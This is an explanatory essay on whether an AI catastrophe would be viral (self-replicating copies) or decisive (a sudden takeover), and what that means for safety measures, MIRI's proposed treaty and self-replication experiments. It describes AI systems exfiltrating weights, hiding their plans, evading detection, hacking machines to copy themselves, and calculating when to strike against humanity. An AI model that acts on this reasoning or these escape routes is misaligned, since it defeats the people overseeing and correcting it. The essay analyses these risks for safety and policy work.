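# Viral or decisive AI catastrophe: how the expected form of the disaster changes safety priorities

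## Two models of AI catastrophe and the measures each makes useful

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about what would follow. Some expect the system to spread from computer to computer, much as malicious software does now, while companies and governments hunt for the copies. Others expect the system to behave well until it is strong enough to take control, and then to do so all at once.

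In the viral model, a dangerous AI does harm by copying itself onto many machines, and defenders have time to act. In the decisive model, it takes control in one move that nobody can reverse. Which model is right affects what safety work to fund and what laws to pass. For example, a team that can remove hostile software from a million computers would be very useful if the viral model is right, but perhaps useless if the decisive model is right.

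### A viral catastrophe, stage by stage

A viral catastrophe begins with one AI system running outside its developer's control. The system may have copied itself out of the company, someone may have stolen it, or the company may have released it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. The system then obtains money, uses it to buy computing power and sets up new copies of itself, which do the same. Researchers use the term "autonomous replication" for an AI system copying itself to new machines and keeping itself running without human help.

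As in an epidemic, whether the population grows or dies out depends on how many new copies each copy sets up before defenders remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that the average is 1.5. A hundred copies become about 5,800 after ten rounds. If defenders get quicker and the average drops to 0.8, the same hundred dwindle to about eleven. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without catching every copy at once if they push the average below one, which is easier against a hundred copies than against a million. The point of no return comes when they can no longer do this, because the copies are in too many places or have changed so much that a fix for one fails on the next. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes that state as one with "no single off switch", only a scattered population of agents that nobody owns.

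A large population of AI copies would be catastrophic only because of what the copies did. The founding text of the viral model, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), considers what thousands or millions of copies might manage with years of running time. They might train more capable successors, or get better at something lethal such as designing biological weapons. Or they might stick to blackmail, ransomware and paying people to commit crimes, at a scale no criminal gang has reached.

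Kinniment and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation". It describes a system that can make money, turn resources into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy fails and try another. In 2023 the agents they tested completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, all of which were easier than replicating and adapting in the real world. That result is now out of date, since models have copied themselves between machines in experiments.

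Later researchers have divided the concept differently. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built a set of tests called RepliBench, divide it into four parts: getting resources, getting the weights out, getting onto new computers, and staying there. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses two: the model's theft of its own weights and its adaptation to new surroundings. The METR definition deliberately omits escape, because somebody else may leak or steal the weights. For an open-weight model, the theft is unnecessary and only the adaptation remains.

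### A decisive catastrophe, stage by stage

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) gives a compact version called "the classic takeover". An AI in a laboratory becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. It uses this skill to improve itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Eventually it escapes onto the internet, where it secretly gathers influence and resources. Then it strikes, and humanity is no longer the dominant force on Earth.

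In this scenario, the point of no return comes before the attack, when the AI becomes able to win. The defenders may still believe that all is well. Safety researchers call the change from apparent cooperation to open hostility a "treacherous turn". Even in the classic version, though, the AI spends a period out in the world, gathering resources on machines that belong to somebody. People who cite the scenario tend to give that period little attention.

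Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the decisive model from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines designing ever better machines, through the novelist Vernor Vinge to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who from 2001 warned that this process might take days or even hours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the model's central term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): a "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead in power large enough for its holder to overcome all opponents together.

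Bostrom's argument for how such a lead could arise depends on timing. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter, reports that leading projects in past technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the transition to superintelligence takes longer than that, several projects will be going through it at once. If it takes less time, the leader may finish before the runner-up has really started. Even if the runner-up is close behind in time, accelerating progress can leave it far less capable when it matters.

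### The beliefs that separate them

That argument depends heavily on a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months. Pimpale sets a tighter limit of hours to weeks and counts months to years as slow. Today's language models need long training runs, unlike the hand-written program that Bostrom's generation could imagine rewriting itself in an afternoon. Pimpale concludes that the current approach would give a slow takeoff "at best".

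The evidence since then points slightly the other way. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company's Jack Clark went further, saying that each new Claude "could be built by the version before it". Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and volume of code is a poor measure of research progress. They make acceleration more plausible but don't show that the climb would take weeks instead of years.

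A fast climb is also not enough unless one system can outmatch all the others combined. In a dissenting passage written for Grace's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread because their inventors sell or lease them, and that a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He added in the comments that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

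One commenter replied that an AI need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal. Christiano thought governments were likelier to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it plunder everyone else. His starting figure is also out of date. Fortune put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion, and though a valuation is not a yearly budget, a company of that size would need to grow by a much smaller multiple. Christiano also granted that a very fast jump in capability, especially one that surprised most of the world, would produce a decisive advantage. Much of the dispute about dominance is therefore the same dispute about speed. The rest concerns physical obstacles. A new weapon may need energy and slow experiments, as the critics Pimpale collects point out, and its victims may still be able to retaliate.

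The viral model assumes that early failures are visible and recoverable. On this view, the first escaped copies will be clumsy, somebody will notice, and the next defence will be better. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) offers some support. It recounts Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into real systems during a test that should have had no internet access. But the company had told those models that they were in a simulation, so they had no reason to hide anything. The decisive model is about a system that has a reason to hide what it is doing, and clumsy failures by other systems are weak evidence about how it would behave.

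People mention beliefs about hardware least often, and these do not correspond neatly to the other beliefs. If a dangerous AI needs a large data centre, it cannot spread over ordinary machines, which makes the viral model much less plausible. If it runs on modest equipment, copies can hide almost anywhere, but they would still have far less computing power than a leading laboratory and would have to keep pace with its newer models while avoiding removal. The decisive model is compatible with either hardware requirement, but the consequences differ a lot. A system that needs a giant data centre depends on a particular building and its power supply. Grace's summary similarly notes that large AI development projects are easy to watch, while small ones that were secret from the outset are hard to trace.

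### Between the two ends

Few scenarios in the literature are purely viral or purely decisive. Sotala explains why an AI might act before it is sure to win. Suppose two systems could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first, so each should act when its own chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In the scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems reason this way, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala coined "major strategic advantage" for the power such systems would have, which is enough to kill at least ten million people but not to rule. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) allows for a long struggle even against superintelligent opponents, "since power takes time to accrue".

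Either kind of catastrophe can also lead to the other. Copies that nobody manages to remove could train a successor that takes control in one move. A failed attempt to take control could damage the world's institutions and leave copies scattered over the internet.

A catastrophe can be slow without being viral, however. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the decisive hypothesis with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions and markets until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. This can happen without an escaped system, so there may be no copies to find and take down.

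### Prevention, response and resilience

The usual way to sort safety measures comes from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Adapted to AI, prevention stops a dangerous system from being built, run or let loose. Response detects, contains and removes a system already out of control. Resilience is work done in advance that reduces what the system, or the effort to stop it, can damage; a hospital that can run for a week without a network has some. (In the original, resilience is about whether any humans survive and rebuild.)

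Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g, and resilience lowers e. Defenders can lower g under the viral model, but under the decisive model g is close to 1 and no effort will reduce it.

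The table gives the value that each model, in its plain form, is usually said to put on six common measures.

| Measure | Layer | Viral model | Decisive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training: legal caps on how powerful a model anyone may build | Prevention | Useful, but too late for models already public | Essential |
| Alignment research: making AI systems pursue the goals people intend | Prevention | Useful, but others can retrain a stolen or public model | Essential |
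| Compute monitoring: tracking who holds or rents large amounts of AI computing power, and for what | Prevention and response | Useful for finding copies | Useful for enforcing limits on training |
| Identity checks: making cloud companies verify their customers | Prevention and response | Useful, since copies must rent machines | Of little use |
| Hardening: making devices, networks and infrastructure more difficult to break into | Resilience, and slows spread | Very useful | Of little use |
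| Takedown capacity: the ability to find hostile software and remove it from many machines | Response | Essential | Useless after the move |

Many people treat it as obvious that if the catastrophe comes as a single decisive move, only prevention before deployment is worth anything. The decisive column rests on this thesis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that existential risks demand prevention because nobody can learn from the failure afterwards. The slogan that humanity must succeed on the "first critical try" expresses the same idea. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports a still stronger view among those who expect extinction, that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is itself the irreversible act. People who hold this view disagree about whether the takeover would then be sudden or gradual.

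The columns may not divide so cleanly. *Here is a little Q&A*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats autonomous replication as a greater danger than most others, yet its first request is for a nonproliferation treaty, which is a preventive measure. The viral model also has a point of no return, and anyone who thinks it is near will want to stop the first copy.

The decisive column also has problems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish harms that cascade through many small steps, as epidemics do, from harms that grow by "leverage", in a few large jumps. They class a sudden AI takeover as leverage, while allowing that it might be a very rapid cascade. Leverage leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one jump would achieve a lot, and people can identify the likely jumps beforehand. Resilience can also matter when response is hopeless. For a large asteroid, where g is close to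 1, they recommend both prevention and resilience. The thesis therefore requires that neither g nor e can be changed, which is more plausible for an AI than for an asteroid because an AI can look for survivors.

The word "deployment" can refer to public release or to internal deployment, the industry's term for a company's use of its own model before or without releasing it. Sotala's classic takeover begins inside the laboratory during internal deployment, so a safety rule that takes effect on public release would not cover it.

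## A proposed treaty against building superintelligence

A safety rule that covers internal deployment has to apply before the model is finished, and the strictest such rule would stop anyone from training it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants governments to do this worldwide. Its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argued for this in their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the institute published a draft treaty two months later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains the treaty and defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Together, the book and the treaty give the fullest set of priorities anyone has drawn from the decisive model of catastrophe.

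### Why there would be only one try

Yudkowsky was writing about the "first critical try" well before the book. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he thought human scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and as many failed attempts as they needed, but he worries that they won't get those attempts.

The argument distinguishes between the time before and after some AI becomes able to kill everyone and resist correction. A badly aligned AI would lose a fight with humanity before that point and win one after it, so from then on the AI's goals must never lead it to fight.

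An AI that understands this has a reason to behave well until it can win. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with goals of its own has a 10% chance of taking over if it tries today and a 95% chance if it waits a year, and that people will delete it if it fails. If there is a 40% risk that the developer will retrain or replace it during that year, waiting gives it a 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% chance. Trying today would be the better choice only if that risk were above about 89%.

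Every safety test before that point therefore examines an AI too weak to take over. Researchers can stage fake opportunities for such an AI, but they cannot safely observe one that has a real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a colleague whom you intend to make dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but he would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so you would learn little from his good behavior.

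If the real test goes badly, nobody can run it again. Space probe engineers have a similar problem, since they can rehearse on the ground for years but can't reach the craft after launch. They sometimes succeed, but they understand their machines far better than anyone understands a large neural network.

The argument applies even if AI improves slowly and smoothly, though many readers take it for a claim about fast takeoff. There will still be some first day on which a takeover could succeed, and safety methods that worked the day before will have to keep working. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that an AI past that point would win so thoroughly that nobody could recover. They are sure it would, and according to the book's website, the contest "wouldn't even be close".

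If they are right, takedown capacity is worth almost nothing. Until the AI makes its decisive move, it is doing its job and there is no hostile software to remove, and afterwards the people who would remove it are dead or powerless.

Hardening defenses does little better. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. They suggest biological weapons, advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation. Even where defenders could eventually win, as they might in computer security, they expect a period in which AI systems can attack infrastructure that nobody has finished repairing. The attacker can also choose its method. If there are ten ways to attack and defenders have an independent 90% chance of blocking each, their chance of blocking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or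 about 35%.

### Copying in the book's own scenario

The middle of the book is a story about an AI named Sable. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the story a "sci-fi parable". Sable hides its plans from its developer, gets its weights out of the company and runs on machines the developer is not watching, where it gathers money and human helpers. Later it releases an engineered virus, and the damage makes people more dependent on AI.

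Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold the viral model, although their account of the escape could suggest it if read alone. In the viral model, the harm grows with the number of copies, whereas Sable copies itself so that its developer can't switch it off and so that it can prepare unobserved. Beyond a certain point, more copies would work against Sable by making detection more likely. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of being noticed in a given month, the chance that somebody notices at least one is about 10% with a hundred copies, and with ten thousand it is practically certain.

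A team that can spot a few hundred suspicious servers might therefore be very useful against Sable, while one that can clean a million infected computers would be of little use. Finding Sable while it is hiding and cannot yet win could still prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as only one possibility, so blocking this route would not reassure them. But any plan that needs a period of hidden preparation is vulnerable to detection in the same way.

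### What the treaty would forbid

The idea of a worldwide limit on training predates the book. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The book's website also has a draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which the writers admit that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. The institute's draft of November 2025 has fifteen articles. The United States and China would start the treaty, other countries would join, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

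The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs, and chips in "H100-equivalents", named after the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip. The main terms below come from MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

| Subject | Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | Stronger models built by using more computing power |
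| Medium training runs | Above 10²² operations, developers report their code and data, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve | Trials of banned methods on a smaller scale |
| Further training of finished models | Ban above 10²³ operations | Upgrades that turn an existing model into a dangerous one |
| Chip clusters | Anything above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, moves to a monitored facility | Secret training |
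| New chips | The technical body tracks production and approves sales | Hidden stocks of chips |
| Research | Bans or controls on more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips | Progress that makes the other limits useless |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice | A sudden dash by a departing member |

The training ban is severe. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted number of operations, and by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models using more than ten times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system. Companies could keep using models that already exist.

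The cluster limit would make large training runs very slow for anyone trying to cheat by staying just under it. According to *Article II* of the website's draft, one H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half that speed, would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴, which is still less computation than was used to train DeepSeek-R1. The largest recent training runs, at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take the same cluster about two thousand years. At least one reader of the proposal has asked for a limit of 64 chips instead.

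This margin would not last without the ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a single H100 could do what takes sixteen today after about two and a half years. MIRI puts an H100 at only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so home computers could do the same a year or two later. A single invention can also cause a large drop at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

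AI chips would be easier to monitor than research, because they are expensive and only a handful of companies make them. Governments would use supply records, electricity use and intelligence agencies to find chips that have already been sold, and would keep inspectors on site until tamper-resistant monitoring works on the chips themselves. Members could demand inspections at short notice, and a member under suspicion would have five days to answer. To police research, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That makes the task possible, but governments would still be questioning scientists about what they are thinking of working on.

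Enforcement escalates from sanctions and visa bans to cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility that is building superintelligence. States could use force only in an emergency or after trying everything else. These powers extend to countries outside the treaty, because a ban that stopped only its members would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps two years before somebody else did. MIRI argues that not every country needs to join if the members control advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing.

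The treaty would give the coalition a great deal of power. Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to halt everyone else's technology while continuing one's own, and he thinks an enforceable treaty backing a joint AI project would give the governments leading it that advantage. MIRI's draft would not meet the second half of that definition, because the United States and China would stop too. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they consider this a smaller danger than a private company controlling a superintelligence.

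Someone who holds the viral model would want the treaty's register of the world's large chip clusters, which would greatly help a search for escaped copies. But the register would not cover small machines, which are often enough to run a model that took a data centre to train. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, yet it runs on a single H100. Copies of such a model could spread for years without anyone breaking the sixteen-chip rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a trained model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control the running of models as well as their training, which would be far more intrusive.

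### Would smaller failures come first?

According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People who expect a viral catastrophe and people who expect a decisive one disagree most about the last question.

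Critics who expect gradual progress think there would be warning signs before a catastrophe. Developers release new models every few months, each a little more capable and with a little more freedom to act. If models tended to deceive their makers, they argue, some would surely do it badly long before any model could kill everyone. Nobody would notice only if models that make mistakes in their ordinary work never made one while hiding their intentions.

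It would also have to hold back for the benefit of a later model. A model that expects its developer to retire it within the year faces a replacement risk close to 100%, well above the 89% at which striking at once became the better choice in the example above. Unless it counts its successor's success as its own, it should strike now, with a 10% chance of success. Nine in ten such attempts would fail, and people would learn from them.

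In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, the security expert Zack Korman expects bad events that fall short of extinction and give people a chance to stop. Shapira objected that Korman was imagining somebody with a "big red button" for all the AI companies, and said he could not see who that person was. Korman answered that another company could raise the alarm and that, if OpenAI could no longer stop its own system, Donald Trump could order a drone strike on it.

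Defenders of the book have a better reply than the missing button. A developer who catches a model deceiving people will train it until the deception is no longer visible, but can't be sure whether the model has become honest or has learned to avoid situations in which it gets caught. Repeating the process with ten models does not remove the doubt about the eleventh, which may be the first that could win.

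Recent events partly support each side. In a post marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were breaking into other companies by July. These failures came early and humanity survived them, as the gradualists predicted. But the public heard about them only at the end of July and learned their full extent in August, and such delays are a problem for defenders who depend on early warnings. The critics have the stronger case that warnings will come, but they have yet to show that fixing the failures people see makes unseen ones rarer.

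In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the book's whole style of argument. They complain that it lacks the evidence the book's title promises. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair as far as it goes. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it made its move, good behaviour can never be strong evidence of safety. Some people who share the book's worry have named results that would shift their view a little, such as near-zero failure rates on today's safety tests or a full explanation of how a tiny 2019 model, GPT-2 Small, works. They say even these probably wouldn't change their overall view.

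Asterisk's *More Was Possible* traces the first two thirds of the book to blog posts and mailing lists from about 2005 to 2008, when proponents of its argument expected one AI to improve itself explosively. The claim about a first critical try does not depend on that expectation. Without explosive self-improvement, however, it is less clear that a single AI would cross the critical point alone, with no rival of similar strength to expose or obstruct it.

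### Could a first strike be certain enough?

An AI that does wait still needs a plan that works against defences it can't practise on without giving itself away. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, doubts that such a plan exists. He accepts that machines may become better than people at everything and objects only to the last step of extinction scenarios, which he says they cover in a few vague paragraphs. He argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being noticed. He also rejects the comparison with a chess beginner, who can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how, because the physical world, unlike a chessboard, contains friction and shortages that intelligence can't eliminate.

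An AI may have ten routes of attack to choose from, but each route has many steps, and all of them must work. A plan with ten steps that each have a 90% chance of working succeeds about 35% of the time. To reach 95% overall, the AI needs each step to work 99.5% of the time, including steps that nobody has ever taken. Pimpale adds that a new weapon may fail on first use. In his analysis, a state that wants to strike without suffering for it must also destroy the enemy's ability or will to retaliate, or protect itself from the retaliation.

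Several of these objections have reasonable answers. Nobody had tested the Hiroshima bomb's design in a full explosion, but it worked because the physicists understood it well enough. An AI could test most components of a plan separately, under cover of ordinary research. It also might not need to hide its preparations. In *AI 2027*, the scenario Kaveh chose to criticize, the AIs build up industry over several years, and people profiting from new factories have little reason to inspect them for hostile intent. Retaliation is a poor deterrent against an AI whose copies are scattered, because there is no central target to bomb.

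An AI in a single data centre is much easier to threaten than one that has spread. Its opponents can cut the power or, as Korman suggests, send drones. So the AI may need to spread before it can make a decisive move, which gives defenders another reason to look for copies even if they expect a decisive catastrophe.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether a side that can win will strike. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the United States could deliver atomic weapons and the Soviet Union could not, and some senior American officers wanted to attack before the advantage disappeared. As Pimpale recounts, the proposal never got beyond a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower recoiled at the number of people an attack would kill. An AI that didn't care about human deaths would lack that reason for restraint.

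The need for near certainty gives hardening a value that the near-zero score leaves out. If an AI can wait and will attack only at a 95% chance of winning, defences that cut its chance to 80% would delay the attack, even though they would probably fail in a war. If an AI has to act soon and will attack at 30%, the same defences make its attack more likely to fail. Pimpale also expects the first decisive weapon to be foreseeable, much as H. G. Wells described atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one. If so, defenders can prepare for some of the most likely attacks with some hope of withstanding them.

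Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still put prevention first, because an AI may grow stronger while it waits, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it to work on alignment. A summary from their institute, MIRI, lists resilient infrastructure among the things to build during the extra time a treaty would provide. So MIRI thinks hardening is useful but not enough on its own.

### The proposal in late 2026

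No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues did not expect any to do so immediately. They describe a path that starts with domestic tracking of chips and a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of large training runs and then negotiated limits.

Support for the underlying ban has grown quickly. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Yudkowsky, who had sought this kind of attention for years, named the day "Coxon Day".

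On the same day, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence and commit the United Kingdom to seeking an international ban. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, advocates these measures. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he calls the bill the first of its kind in the world and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced American legislation with the same aim. He dismisses the AI companies' calls to "pace" development because, he argues, reaching an uncontrollable system more slowly does nothing about the danger. That argument holds only if nobody can use the extra time to learn how to control the system.

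The proposal still draws opposition. In June, Persuasion published Miotti's article *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, and the magazine also ran a reply, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. The reply calls the takeover story a science-fiction trope and warns that a ban could deprive people of tools against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. The treaty's exemptions for medicine and other narrow uses answer part of this objection, but they would not cover a general system that was also good at designing vaccines.

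Paul Christiano's shift is more surprising. In 2014, Grace published his doubts about a sudden leap in power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz considers such a rapid loss of control realistic but unlikely.

Shorter timelines make a treaty more urgent but also harder to make work. Scher and colleagues drafted theirs on the assumption that governments would act before any model could automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, they say, limits on training will not be enough, because the model could find more efficient methods that compensate for having fewer chips. Anthropic's report that Claude writes most of the company's code does not prove that such a model exists. But inspectors who arrived in 2027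 might have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as what companies are training, and the draft has few provisions for monitoring existing models.

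## Experiments in which AI models copy themselves to other machines

Since METR's tests in 2023, other researchers have tested AI self-copying on machines ranging from data-centre servers to television boxes. Which safety measures would help depends heavily on the kind of machine.

### From separate skills to complete runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench in 2025. Black and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, that covered the skills a self-copying system would need. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when given the hardest versions. The scores are high partly because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds on one try in fifteen would score about 50%.

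The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running for long. No model had to carry out all the steps in a row.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole sequence for its paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Its researchers started an AI agent on one computer and told it to break into another, copy a model there and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Over a similar period, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% (GPT-5) to 33% (GPT-5.4).

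Those models have no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model from the Qwen series, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen models copied their own weights. One with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 19% of runs, and a newer one with only 27 billion succeeded in 33%.

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate to 15%. But refusals are a weak defence, because they often depended on how the researchers described the task, and anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away.

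The main obstacle for the older models came after breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Later models improved mainly at moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software to run, which is ordinary engineering work that AI companies want their models to do well. A developer that withheld hacking skills from its models would therefore remove only part of their ability to copy themselves.

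The copies could also copy themselves. In one test, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human helped after the first instruction.

However, the targets were easy to attack. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and held login details that real websites rarely expose. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. On the open internet, it would have to find a poorly protected server with a chip powerful enough to run the model. The Palisade team thinks this search would probably be the main bottleneck.

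### A worm that devises its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, tested how a computer worm driven by an AI model spreads through a whole network. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop one by repairing the flaws it uses. The team's worm uses an open-weight model to work out how to attack each machine. It is designed to run the model on captured machines that have powerful chips, and copies on weaker machines send their requests to those machines.

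The researchers released the worm 15 times, for a week each time, into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average it took control of 23 and installed itself on 20, or 62% of the network. It needed about five days to reach half the machines.

Only about a third of the worm's 954 attempts produced a new copy, but when one copy failed on a machine, others tried again. A defence that blocks two in three attacks would therefore only delay such a worm, unless somebody notices the failures and acts on them. The worm also used published warnings to break into machines through flaws that became public after its model's training had ended, and 61% of those attempts succeeded. Owners who take months to install security updates would be badly exposed to such a worm.

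The number of infected machines grew at a steady rate and then levelled off, whereas an epidemic accelerates at first. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence of explosive growth, though a network of 33 machines is too small to show what would happen among millions.

The conditions also favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers supplied ready-made tools for installing new copies. In the main runs, all copies drew on a shared pool of chips, so the worm did not have to set up its model on captured machines. Copying might take longer if it did. In a separate test, the worm set up the model and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

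### Anthropic's television boxes

The Palisade and Toronto copies needed servers with expensive AI chips, which are fairly rare. Anthropic's post of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, is about household devices, which are far more common and seldom well protected. The post describes tests of several parts of the self-replication process, but no test covered all of it.

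In one test, researchers checked whether cheap devices could run a useful model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, they connected 15 unbranded Android television boxes, costing about $55 each, and split a 26-billion-parameter Google model between them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so a 100-word paragraph would take more than five minutes.

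Another test measured whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model installed itself successfully on eight of nine types, including Apple computers, a small Nvidia board and several kinds of data-centre chip. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* adds that the model's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, without any retraining, when each generation of copies left notes for the next.

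The test closest to real spreading used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find each device, transfer files to it and get a model running there. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed all three steps without GLM-5.2's help.

The researchers had left a maintenance connection open on every device, with no login required, so GLM-5.2 did not have to defeat any security. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the result an "upper bound on real-world success". Some cheap television boxes do leave the factory with the same connection open, so the setup is not entirely artificial.

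The other simplification is more serious. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, about 250 times the memory of the better television boxes. It stayed on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The smaller model could not have spread itself.

To replicate autonomously on household devices, a model would have to be small enough to fit on them and capable enough to spread. Anthropic projects that a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer could be capable enough by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed summer 2027.

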